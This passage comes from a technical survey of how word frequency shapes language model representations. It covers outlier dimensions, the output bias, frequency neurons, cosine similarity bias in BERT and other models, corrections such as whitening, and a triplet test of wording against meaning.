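Li and colleagues fitted the distributions on 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus and scored the tokens of 5,000 others. In the lower layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, common tokens were near the centre and rare tokens at the edge. The scores correlated strongly with log frequency in these layers, and the correlation weakened with depth. A small correlation remained in the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, but not of XLNet. They report the correlation as positive, although higher scores for rarer tokens should make it negative, so they presumably reversed the sign of one variable.

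The pattern in the lower layers follows partly from the method. Common tokens make up most of running text, so the centre of the distribution is close to them. If rare tokens occupy another region, they end up at the edge. Fitting the distribution on an equal number of occurrences per token would show how much of the effect comes from this imbalance.

Li and colleagues leave open why the correlation fades. One likely reason is the growing influence of context. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that states of the same token spread out with depth in two of these three models, which makes a token's usual location a weaker guide to how far a single state is from the centre. The fading correlation isn't evidence that the frequency information has gone, because a probe could still read it easily in the upper layers.

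All three models are old and small, and repeating the measurement on a current one requires some changes. The covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries for BERT's 768 dimensions and 8.4 million for Llama 3 8B's 4,096. The original 1,000 sentences contain only about 15,000 tokens, far too few to estimate the larger matrix reliably. Many current models also have massive activations. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) describes these as values about 1,000 times the average that occur only at particular positions or tokens, such as punctuation marks, and mostly in the middle layers. A few such values can dominate the covariance matrix, so it is best to leave these positions out of the fit.

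Jaiswal and colleagues studied the middle layers more recently, but their results are weak evidence about frequency. They suspected that poorly trained embeddings make the hidden states of rare tokens hard to tell apart. To test this, they put pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" into identical sentences and measured the straight-line distance between the hidden states. The distance was close to zero in most layers and grew only near the final ones. But the pairs also included "their" and "there", which are both very common. Hidden states also get longer with depth, so small absolute distances are expected in early layers. A better test would divide each distance by the typical length of the hidden states in its layer and compare rare pairs with equally similar common ones.

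The proposed remedy gives every layer access to extra embeddings that depend only on the token. Trained on the same data, the modified model predicted text better than the unmodified model in all ten frequency bands. Gains in every band show that the extra embeddings help, but not that they help because rare tokens were undertrained.

### The frequency direction in the output bias

At the last layer, the question changes from how common the current word is to how common the predicted word is. In GPT-2, the final normalization ends by adding a learned bias vector $b$, and the model multiplies the result by the output matrix. If $\hat h$ is the normalized state before the bias and $w_t$ the output row of token $t$, the token's score is

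$$w_t \cdot (\hat h + b) = w_t \cdot \hat h + w_t \cdot b.$$

The second term is the same in every context, so it gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that this term closely follows word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in GPT-2 small. The vector $b$ therefore points along a frequency direction in the output matrix.

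They then removed the bias and compared the average predicted distribution with the word frequencies in the training text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, which then predicted rare words too often. The divergence rose to 0.34 in the medium model and only to 0.17 in the two largest. Larger models must therefore represent most of the frequency information elsewhere.

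Kobayashi and colleagues also argue that this frequency information isn't in the hidden states before the bias is added. In BERT base, the average absolute cosine between those states and $b$ is 0.08, which they describe as almost orthogonal. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so the overlap is small but nearly three times the chance level. The measurement also covers only the direction of $b$, and frequency could be present in others.

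The bias can be changed without retraining. When Kobayashi and colleagues halved it in GPT-2 large, the generated text became more varied, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 12.7 to 12.9. Removing it from GPT-2 small raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9.

### Neurons that adjust for frequency

A bias is fixed, but a model can also adjust its preference for common words to the context. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons that do this, where a neuron is a single unit inside a feed-forward network. They used the last layer of Pythia 410M because its training text is public and they could count the tokens exactly. Their frequency direction is a list of numbers with one entry per vocabulary token:

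$$v_t = \log p_t - \text{mean}(\log p),$$

where $p_t$ is the token's share of the training text. Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues' vector, it is a direction in the space of output scores. Adding $0.1\,v$ to the scores multiplies the odds of a token against one a hundred times rarer by $100^{0.1}$, or about 1.6.

To find the relevant neurons, they set each neuron to its average activation and measured the absolute change in the model's loss. They then repeated this while restoring the scores along $v$ to their original value. If the change in loss became much smaller, the neuron had been acting mainly through the frequency direction. They found several such neurons in Pythia 410M, and others in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

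When one neuron is more active, the model becomes less confident and its output gets closer to the overall token frequencies. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average favours common tokens more than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

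### Outlier dimensions

Many newer models have no bias in the final normalization. Of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied, only Pythia, OPT and Stable LM 2 have one. But an outlier dimension, a coordinate of the hidden state that has nearly the same large value in every context, can have the same effect. If that coordinate is $k$ and its value is $c$, it adds $c\,W_U[t,k]$ to the score of token $t$, which is again a fixed bonus.

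Researchers first linked outlier dimensions to word frequency in BERT. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied dimensions 308 and 381, where BERT base has unusually large normalization parameters at every layer. They set these 48 parameters, out of 110 million, to zero. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random dimensions had no effect.

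They then correlated the size of the hidden state in these dimensions with the frequency of the input token, and found a different relationship for each. For dimension 381, the correlation was highest in the middle layers, where removing the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, it was high in the early layers and low in the last ones, although removing the dimension hurt word prediction most near the end.

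To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. The first model's training text had a separator token after each sentence, and the second's had about a tenth as many separators. For the third, they randomly replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones, which flattened the frequency distribution. The table shows accuracy on the same test before and after removing the most damaging outlier dimension.

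| Training text | Full model | Without the outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Few separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Flatter token frequencies | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The flatter distribution nearly removed the effect, which supports the frequency explanation. But random replacements also damage the text, and the resulting model was worse to begin with. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the difference. Reducing the frequency of separators, which are very common tokens, made the outlier dimension more important, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one. They also found outlier dimensions in a vision model, which has no words, so skewed word frequencies can't be the only cause.

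Macocco and colleagues studied only the last layer of text-generating models. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. The next table shows how setting the outlier dimensions to zero affected next-word prediction.

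| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
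| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, accuracy fell and the predictions became more varied, because the models chose common words less often. In the reverse experiment, with only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% with 36 random dimensions.

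Macocco and colleagues also found that the model keeps this preference even when a common word would be wrong. When Pythia predicts "States", correctly or incorrectly, the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds relative to a token with no such bonus by almost 150. The model predicts "States" only because the other 5,084 dimensions together favour it more strongly.

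This default is useful because common words are the best guess when the context provides little information. Pythia learns it before most of its outlier dimensions appear. At step 500, the model has only one outlier dimension and predicts only 667 different tokens. It predicts words such as "the" and "and" much more often than they actually occur. Outlier dimensions appear in large numbers around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them clearly affects accuracy by step 16,000. Macocco and colleagues infer that the outlier dimensions take over the default and free the other dimensions to process context.

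BERT, by contrast, predicted common words more often after Puccetti and colleagues removed its outlier dimensions. They changed every layer of a model that fills in masked words and related the dimensions to the frequency of the input token, whereas Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer of next-word models and looked at the frequency of the output token. A researcher who finds an outlier dimension should therefore test its relation to both tokens before assuming that either result applies.

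In OPT and Gemma 2, which are exceptions to this default, the outlier dimensions add almost nothing to the scores of common words. According to Macocco and colleagues' list of model details, these are the only two of the eight models that use the same embedding table for input and output. OPT could raise those scores through its normalization bias instead, as GPT-2 does, but Gemma 2 has no such bias. Two models are too few to show that the shared table is the reason.

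Counting top predictions also exaggerates the preference for common words. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 30% in each of 100 contexts and every other word a lower probability. Even if these probabilities are accurate, "the" will be the top prediction 100 times but the right answer only about 30 times. Averaging the full predicted distributions, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, is a better way to measure frequency bias at the output because it avoids this problem.

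### Relations between words that occur together

How often two words occur together also affects how hidden states represent facts. For example, a researcher can fit a linear map that turns the hidden state for "France" into a vector from which the model produces "Paris". If the same map also works for countries that weren't used to fit it, the model represents the country-capital relation linearly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) found that OLMo and GPT-J consistently represent a factual relation linearly once its subjects and objects have occurred together often enough in the training data. Linear representations can also form at lower frequencies.

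A linear map may fail for a relation because the model has seen too few examples, rather than because this kind of relation has a different form. Counts of single words aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, since two common words may rarely occur together. Pairs that often occur together also tend to be well-known names, whose embeddings have had more training. To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, a study would have to compare relations whose words are equally common individually but occur together at different rates.

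### Separating frequency from what comes with it

Common words tend to be shorter than rare ones, have more senses and occur in more kinds of text. Most of the top 100 English words are also function words, such as "the" and "of". Any of these differences could produce a correlation between frequency and some property of the hidden states. Papadimitriou and Prince found that function words settle earlier than nouns and verbs, but say their method can't separate this from the effect of frequency.

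The simplest way to control for function words is to leave them out or to analyse one part of speech at a time. Matching function words with equally common nouns hardly works for the most common words, because almost no nouns are as common as "the". An effect that appears between the top 100 words and the rest could therefore be entirely grammatical, unless it also appears among nouns at ranks 1,000 to 20,000.

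Word length matters mainly through the tokenizer, which splits rare words more often. A study can use only single-token words and match them for number of letters. It should also count tokens rather than words. The token "or" occurs both as a word and as a piece of other words, so its embedding gets more updates than it would from the word alone. The best counts come from running the model's own tokenizer over its training text, as Stolfo and colleagues could do for Pythia. Papadimitriou and Prince counted words in a different web corpus, and Macocco and colleagues counted tokens in Wikipedia articles. Such substitutes are good enough for common words but less reliable for rare ones.

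A dictionary gives a rough count of a word's senses, and the number of documents containing the word is a simple measure of how varied its contexts are. For example, two words can each occur 10,000 times, one in 9,000 documents and the other in 50 technical manuals. Comparing such words shows whether the total count or the variety of contexts matters.

When matching leaves too few words, regression can include all the variables at once:

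$$y_w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log f_w + \beta_2\,\text{length}_w + \beta_3 \log s_w + \beta_4 \log c_w + \beta_5\,\text{function}_w + \varepsilon_w.$$

Here $y_w$ is the measured property of word $w$ (such as the length of its embedding), $f_w$ is its frequency, $s_w$ is its number of senses, and $c_w$ is the number of documents it occurs in. The last variable is 1 for function words and 0 for others. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates how $y_w$ changes with frequency when the other variables stay the same. Since the variables are closely related, this estimate can be very uncertain. If the other variables account for 90% of the variation in log frequency, the variance of the estimate is ten times what it would be if they were unrelated to log frequency.

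In RSA, a standard significance test on the word pairs would make almost any correlation look reliable, because it treats the pairs as independent. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs, but each word appears in 999 of them. Shuffling the frequencies among the words and recomputing $\tau$ many times gives a fair baseline for the observed $\tau$.

Changing a word's frequency while keeping the word the same is better than any statistical control. Kobayashi and colleagues came close to this when they trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The correlation between the bias term and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The words kept their length and mostly their grammar, so the bias seems to follow frequency itself.

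A cleaner experiment would use invented tokens, as Regneri, Scheller and Laue did to study meaning. Before training a small model, a researcher could replace a random 1% of the occurrences of "walk" with a new token. The new token would have the same meanings and grammar as "walk" but would be about a hundred times rarer. This wouldn't damage the sentences the way Puccetti and colleagues' random replacements did. The researcher could also separate the effect of the number of occurrences from that of the variety of contexts by replacing the same number of occurrences in two training runs, taking them from a few documents in one run and from many in the other.

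## How word frequency biases cosine similarity

In BERT, word frequency affects both the hidden states and the cosines between them. Two uses of a common word get a lower cosine than two uses of a rare word, even when people judge both pairs equally similar. The main evidence comes from *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022).

### Cosine against human judgement

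Their first dataset, Word-in-Context (WiC), has about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a noun or verb. Experts labelled each pair by whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. "Carry", for example, means different things in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Zhou and colleagues averaged the last four layers of BERT base at the shared word and computed the cosine between the two sentences' vectors. They then fitted one regression line to the same-meaning pairs and another to the different-meaning pairs, so that a difference in meaning couldn't pass for an effect of frequency:

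$$\cos = 1.008 - 0.0109 \log_2 f \ \text{ (same)}, \qquad \cos = 0.998 - 0.0141 \log_2 f \ \text{ (different)},$$

where $f$ is the estimated number of times the word occurs in BERT's training text. For a fairly rare word and one about a thousand times as common, the lines give these average cosines:

| | 4,096 occurrences | 4.2 million occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Different meaning | 0.83 | 0.69 |

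A rare word used in two different senses has a higher cosine similarity, on average, than a common word used twice in the same sense. The cutoff that best separated same-sense from different-sense pairs in the training data was 0.8. Pairs above it are classified as having the same sense, but both rare-word averages are above it and both common-word averages are below it. Individual pairs vary a lot around these averages, since frequency accounts for only 13% to 14% of the variance. Still, among the 10% of pairs with the most common words, experts labelled 54% as having the same meaning, while only 25% were above the cutoff.

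Controlling for the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech, and whether the word has the same form in both sentences reduced the slopes only to −0.0096 and −0.0126. The regression does not control for how varied a word's contexts are, so part of the remaining effect may come from common words appearing in more kinds of sentences, even within one sense.

The second dataset, Stanford Contextualized Word Similarity (SCWS), also has pairs of different words, which people rated on a ten-point scale. In a regression that included ratings and senses, each doubling of frequency lowered the cosine by 0.008 for pairs of different words and by 0.016 for two uses of the same word. Each extra rating point raised the cosine by 0.020. For two different words, a thousandfold increase in the frequency of both therefore lowers the cosine about as much as a four-point drop in rating.

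That comparison makes the bias look larger than it is. Cosine follows human ratings only loosely, so one rating point corresponds to a small change in cosine. In the reverse regression, which predicts ratings from cosine, a thousandfold difference in frequency changes the predicted rating by about 0.76 points. Including frequency raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so although the bias is systematic, most of the disagreement between cosine and human ratings has other causes.

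"Understates" is also relative, because cosine has no fixed conversion into human ratings. If a single cutoff or regression line fits the data as a whole and common words come out too low, rare words must come out too high. An earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), describes errors in both directions. After conversion to the rating scale, BERT's cosine for "alcohol" and "chemistry" was 5.8, while people rated the pair 3.6. For "eliminate" and "out" it was 0.76, while people rated the pair 4.4.

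### The region a word occupies

A word's hidden state differs between sentences, so its states occupy a region. Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this region for 39,621 words by taking ten occurrences of each word and computing the radius of the smallest sphere that contains all ten states. More frequent words tended to have larger radii, with a correlation of 0.62 between radius and log frequency. Among the WiC words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in radius, the number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%.

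Larger regions also overlap more. The 2021 paper trained classifiers to identify which of 1,000 words a hidden state came from, given one example of each word. They were wrong 40% of the time for words with over 10 million occurrences and 3% of the time for words with 100 to 1,000. The paper also found that the regions of African country names have on average 85% of the radius of North American ones, and that BERT separates African country names from each other less clearly than European ones.

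The papers explain the link to cosine in two dimensions. Picture a word's states as a disc of radius $r$ whose centre is at distance $d$ from the origin. Seen from the origin, the disc spans an angle of

$$2\theta = 2\arcsin\frac{r}{d}.$$

Let $d = 10$, and let the vector of a second word point along the edge of the disc. Suppose people would call the words similar wherever the cosine is at least 0.9, an angle of at most 25.8°. The states of a rare word with $r = 2$ span 23.1°, so all of them count as similar. The states of a common word with $r = 5$ span 60°. If they are spread evenly over that angle, only 43% of them count as similar, and the lowest cosine is 0.5.

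The result depends on where the second vector points. If it stays 40° from the centre of the disc, none of the rare word's states are within 25.8° of it, but 26% of the common word's states are. A larger disc widens the range of cosines in both directions, and understatement follows from the argument only if the second vector stays at the edge as the disc grows.

Zhou and colleagues note that this argument doesn't explain why two uses of the same common word have a low cosine, since that depends on how the states are distributed within the region. A simple assumption fills the gap and also works in many dimensions. Let a word's average state have length $m$, and let its individual states deviate from the average independently, with a mean squared distance of $s^2$. The dot product of two states is then $m^2$ on average, and their squared lengths are about $m^2 + s^2$, so

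$$\cos \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

With $m = 10$, the cosine is 0.86 for $s = 4$ and 0.74 for $s = 6$. Averaging each word's vectors over 20 sentences divides $s^2$ by 20 and raises both cosines to at least 0.98. Averaging should therefore greatly reduce this particular bias.

### Are common words really closer in meaning?

In word2vec and GloVe, which like fastText use one fixed vector per word, the bias is reversed, and common words have higher cosines with each other than rare words do. This could be because common words really are closer in meaning. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested this by randomly shuffling all the words of the English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its original contexts, so meaning could no longer make some pairs of words closer than others.

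They trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText on the shuffled text and averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for each combination of frequency bands. A method without frequency bias would give the same average for every combination. All three gave high averages for pairs of common words and mostly lower ones for other pairs, and the dependence on frequency persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings. The methods therefore create such a pattern by themselves. The test can't show how much of the pattern in normal text is artificial, because shuffling also removes the differences in meaning that would otherwise influence the cosines alongside frequency.

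Valentini and colleagues suggest that a rare word's vector reflects a small and therefore noisy sample of neighbouring words. In shuffled text, common words differ in almost nothing but frequency, so their vectors point in similar directions. The formula above can also describe this if $m$ is the length of the component that all words share and $s$ is the size of the noise. In fixed vectors, $s$ shrinks as a word becomes more common because more examples average out the noise, whereas in BERT, $s$ is the variation between contexts and grows with frequency.

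The direction of the bias can change during training. After one pass through the shuffled text, word2vec's vectors for rare words were still relatively similar to each other, probably because they had hardly moved from their starting values. Pairs of equally rare words also had fairly high cosines in GloVe trained on normal text. A correction fitted to one method can therefore worsen the bias in another.

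The bias can reverse a study's conclusions. A common measure of gender association subtracts a word's cosine with "he" from its cosine with "she". Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000. In GloVe vectors trained on the remaining text, "war" and "battle" appeared more female than "hostess". Valentini and colleagues recommend comparing against words of similar frequency, which avoids the problem without changing any vectors.

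### Discounting by vector length

The first correction aimed at the BERT bias came from Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*. They noticed that a word's average BERT vector tends to be longer the more common the word is, and argued that dividing by these lengths makes the cosine too small. Length alone can't be the cause, because cosine doesn't depend on it. Their correction still works as an adjustment for frequency:

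$$\cos_\alpha(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\alpha(f_x)\,\alpha(f_y)}, \qquad \alpha(f) = 1 + m\,(b - \log f).$$

They fitted $m$ and $b$ on the WiC training pairs, separately for function words and for all other words. For an ordinary word with a log frequency of 15, $\alpha$ is 0.957, so the correction raises the cosine between two uses of the word by 9%. For a function word of the same frequency, it raises the cosine by 13%, although the paper describes the correction as slightly stronger for ordinary words.

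The correction roughly halved the slope of cosine against frequency in the training data. On separate WiC pairs, the share of same-meaning pairs labeled "same" rose from 75% to 84%, but the share of "same" labels that were correct fell from 64% to 61%. Half of these pairs have the same meaning, so the figures imply that overall accuracy fell from about 67% to 65%. Lowering the cutoff for all words would also have identified more same-meaning pairs while mislabeling more different-meaning ones, but the paper doesn't compare the correction with this approach. Corrected values can exceed 1, so code that expects a true cosine may fail.

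### Removing dominant components

Another approach changes the vectors themselves. It subtracts the average vector $\mu$, finds the $k$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ in which the vectors vary most, and removes them:

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(u_i \cdot (x-\mu)\big)\,u_i.$$

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) credits the method to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that these directions encode frequency rather than meaning. Valentini and colleagues also found that the top two directions in their fixed vectors closely follow frequency.

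Subtracting the average can have a large effect by itself. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Removing the top directions is riskier because it deletes everything encoded along them. In a text-generating model, the top direction may encode topic or language, or reflect a few outlier dimensions. Before removing a direction, a researcher should check that it correlates with log frequency and that removing it doesn't lower agreement with human ratings.

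### Whitening and word frequency

Whitening rescales all directions instead of deleting some. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the vectors, the new vector is

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),$$

so the vectors vary equally in every direction. The result again depends on whether $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the vocabulary or running text. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, weight each word $w$, with vector $x_w$, by its share $p(w)$ of running text:

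$$\mu = \sum_w p(w)\,x_w, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_w p(w)\,(x_w-\mu)(x_w-\mu)^\top.$$

Suppose a common word makes up 90% of the text and has the value 1, while a rare word makes up 10% and has the value −1. Subtracting the unweighted average, 0, changes neither value. Subtracting the weighted average, 0.8, moves the common word to 0.2 and the rare word to −1.8. Weighting therefore gives rare words longer vectors, so they count for more in a text embedding that averages word vectors.

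Hidden states collected from running text already have this weighting, because "the" contributes one state per occurrence. For BERT and RoBERTa, Yokoi and colleagues therefore had to undo the weighting to create the unweighted comparison. They tested the methods on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity scores. The table gives the correlation with those scores, multiplied by 100:

| | Unprocessed | Top components removed | Whitened, unweighted | Whitened, weighted |
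|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT base | 63.8 | not reported | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa base | 60.8 | not reported | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Weighted whitening helps the fixed vectors much more than the hidden states. Part of the gain comes from rare words having longer vectors, but the cosine between two single words doesn't depend on vector length, so these scores don't show that the frequency bias between words is gone.

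Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied whitening to word comparisons. In GPT-2's last layer, random vectors had an average cosine of 0.997, so nearly all of them pointed in almost the same direction. Whitening raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 on one word-similarity test and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. But on STS-B it lowered the correlation by 0.055 for BERT, 0.055 for the SimCSE embedding model based on BERT, and 0.034 for the one based on RoBERTa.

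Such losses are plausible because whitening enlarges directions with little variation, even if they contain mostly noise, and can undo useful structure from the extra training. The choice of method also affects conclusions. In 70 tests for social bias, such as whether a model associates certain names with pleasant words, whitening removed 12 significant results and created 10 new ones. Neither Ono and colleagues nor Yokoi and colleagues broke their results down by word frequency, so both report better overall agreement with people but don't show whether the frequency bias shrank.

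### Newer models

A search found no study that repeats the BERT comparison, with human ratings and controls for frequency and senses, on a text-generating model or on an embedding model from 2025 or 2026. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford group's follow-up, also uses BERT. It replaces cosine with the probability that a classifier mistakes one word for another, which raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.54 to 0.67 on one test and by less on two others. The paper gives no results by word frequency. This measure could have its own frequency bias, since classifiers confuse common words more often.

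*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) provides the closest evidence on text-generating models. It studies hubs, which are vectors that appear among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. In the output matrices of five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, hubs were mostly junk tokens, and how often they appeared as neighbours didn't correlate with their frequency. Common tokens were hubs only among the models' predictions. This makes it unlikely that vectors in those matrices are simply closer to the vectors of common words, but it is limited evidence about hidden states in context, and the study has no human ratings.

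*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* reports that the embeddings of common tokens in Pythia and SmolLM2 vary less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. This doesn't contradict the BERT finding, because a token's embedding can be stable between checkpoints while its hidden states differ widely between sentences.

Newer models also have high background similarity. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. It subtracts this baseline $\mu_0$ and rescales, which amounts to $(\cos - \mu_0)/(1 - \mu_0)$. With a baseline of 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5. However, a single baseline per layer can't remove a frequency bias, because it applies the same correction to common and rare words.

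### Checking one's own scores

The check needs word pairs with human ratings, such as WiC or SCWS, and takes five steps.

1. Embed the words exactly as in the intended use, with the same layer, pooling and kind of context. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-8B does poorly on isolated words and that some models are sensitive to a leading space, so a test on bare words may measure a different problem.

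2. Fit a regression with the human rating $h$, the pair's average log frequency $F$, its average log number of senses $S$ and its average number of tokens per word $P$:

$$\cos = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h + \beta_2 F + \beta_3 S + \beta_4 P + \varepsilon.$$

With base-2 logarithms, $10\,\beta_2$ is the shift for about a thousandfold difference in frequency. The analysis should treat pairs of the same word separately from pairs of different words. The confidence interval should come from resampling words rather than pairs, since pairs that share a word aren't independent.

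3. Sort the pairs into five to ten frequency bands. In each band, compare the share of pairs above the cutoff with the share that people call similar. This also reveals a bias that affects only the most common words, which a straight line can miss.

4. Compute the average cosine of unrelated pairs in each band. If it changes with frequency, then frequency affects where words lie. If it is flat but two uses of the same word become less similar as frequency rises, the likelier cause is a wider spread between contexts.

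5. Fit any correction on half of the words and test it on the other half, alongside the simpler options of a different cutoff for all words and a separate cutoff per band. Keep the correction only if $\beta_2$ moves closer to zero and agreement with the ratings doesn't fall in any band.

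## Testing whether shared wording outweighs shared meaning

Word frequency shifts the cosine between single words, and shared words can shift the cosine between whole texts. Texts that share words usually share meaning too, so testing which affects the cosine more requires texts in which the two conflict. Rizwan and colleagues built such a test and ran it on every layer of several recent models.

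### The triplet test

Each test item is a triplet of an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning in different words, and a distractor $d$ with mostly the same words but a different meaning. For example, the anchor "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" has the paraphrase "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes" and the distractor "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes".

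The test computes one embedding $h_\ell(x)$ per text $x$ at each layer $\ell$ and uses the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1:

$$d_\ell(x,y) = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\big(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(y)\big)}.$$

A triplet is a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate is the share of successes in the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all triplets:

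$$\text{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,d),\, d_\ell(p,d)\}\,\big].$$

Suppose the pizza-box anchor has a cosine of 0.82 with its paraphrase and 0.91 with its distractor. The distances are $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.60$ and $\sqrt{0.18} = 0.42$, so the triplet is a failure because the anchor is closer to the distractor. It would also be a failure if the anchor were closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor, but the paraphrase were closer to the distractor than to the anchor.

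If neither wording nor meaning had any systematic effect, each of the three distances would be equally likely to be the smallest, and the success rate would be one third. A rate well below that means that something brings the distractor closer to the other texts. A rate above one third means that shared meaning often outweighs shared wording, though wording may still have an influence.

A purely lexical representation that treats each text as a vector of word counts clearly fails the pizza-box triplet, because the anchor has a cosine of 0.89 with the distractor and 0.60 with the paraphrase.

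### The two test sets

The pizza-box captions come from SugarCrepe++. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024, *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*) started from an existing collection that pairs a correct image caption with a wrong one in nearly the same words. They used the language model Mistral 7B to write a second correct caption in different words, then used it with a different prompt to check that the meaning had stayed the same. Two human experts corrected the remaining errors. Rizwan and colleagues used only the texts, a total of 4,752 triplets.

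CounterFact consists of unfinished factual statements, such as the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from". Its paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and its distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". For each of 5,000 anchors, Rizwan and colleagues chose the five of ten distractors with the most similar wording and formed 25 triplets. The triplets of one anchor aren't independent, so the 125,000 evaluations give less precise results than the same number of independent ones would.

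CounterFact is also the weaker test of the effect of wording. In the example, the paraphrase shares three of its five words with the anchor ("Justin", "Fleming" and "was"), while the distractor shares only two. Counting shared words is therefore enough to identify the paraphrase, and a model can do well on such items by matching names.

Rizwan and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. KaLM is a modified Gemma 3 in which every position can attend to the whole text, including later words.

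### Changed objects, attributes and relations

The embedding models separated paraphrases from distractors almost perfectly on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did well when the distractor replaced an object but often failed when it changed an attribute or a relation.

Dumpala and colleagues had earlier tested nine other embedding models on the same captions. They counted a model as correct on an item if the two correct captions were more similar to each other than either was to the wrong one. With cosine similarity, this is the same as the triplet test. They also had four graduate students each pick the wrong caption out of three for 150 randomly chosen items. The table gives the range of success rates for the nine models.

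| Edit | Triplets | Example | Nine embedding models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 1,652 | "wall" becomes "ceiling" | 91–97% | 97% |
| Replace attribute | 788 | "open" becomes "closed" | 74–87% | 98% |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | "inside" becomes "outside" | 70–81% | 97% |
| Swap attribute | 666 | "brown colored" describes the hydrant, not the water | 24–49% | 93% |
| Swap object | 245 | the child looks at the spoon, not the cupcake | 16–47% | 97% |

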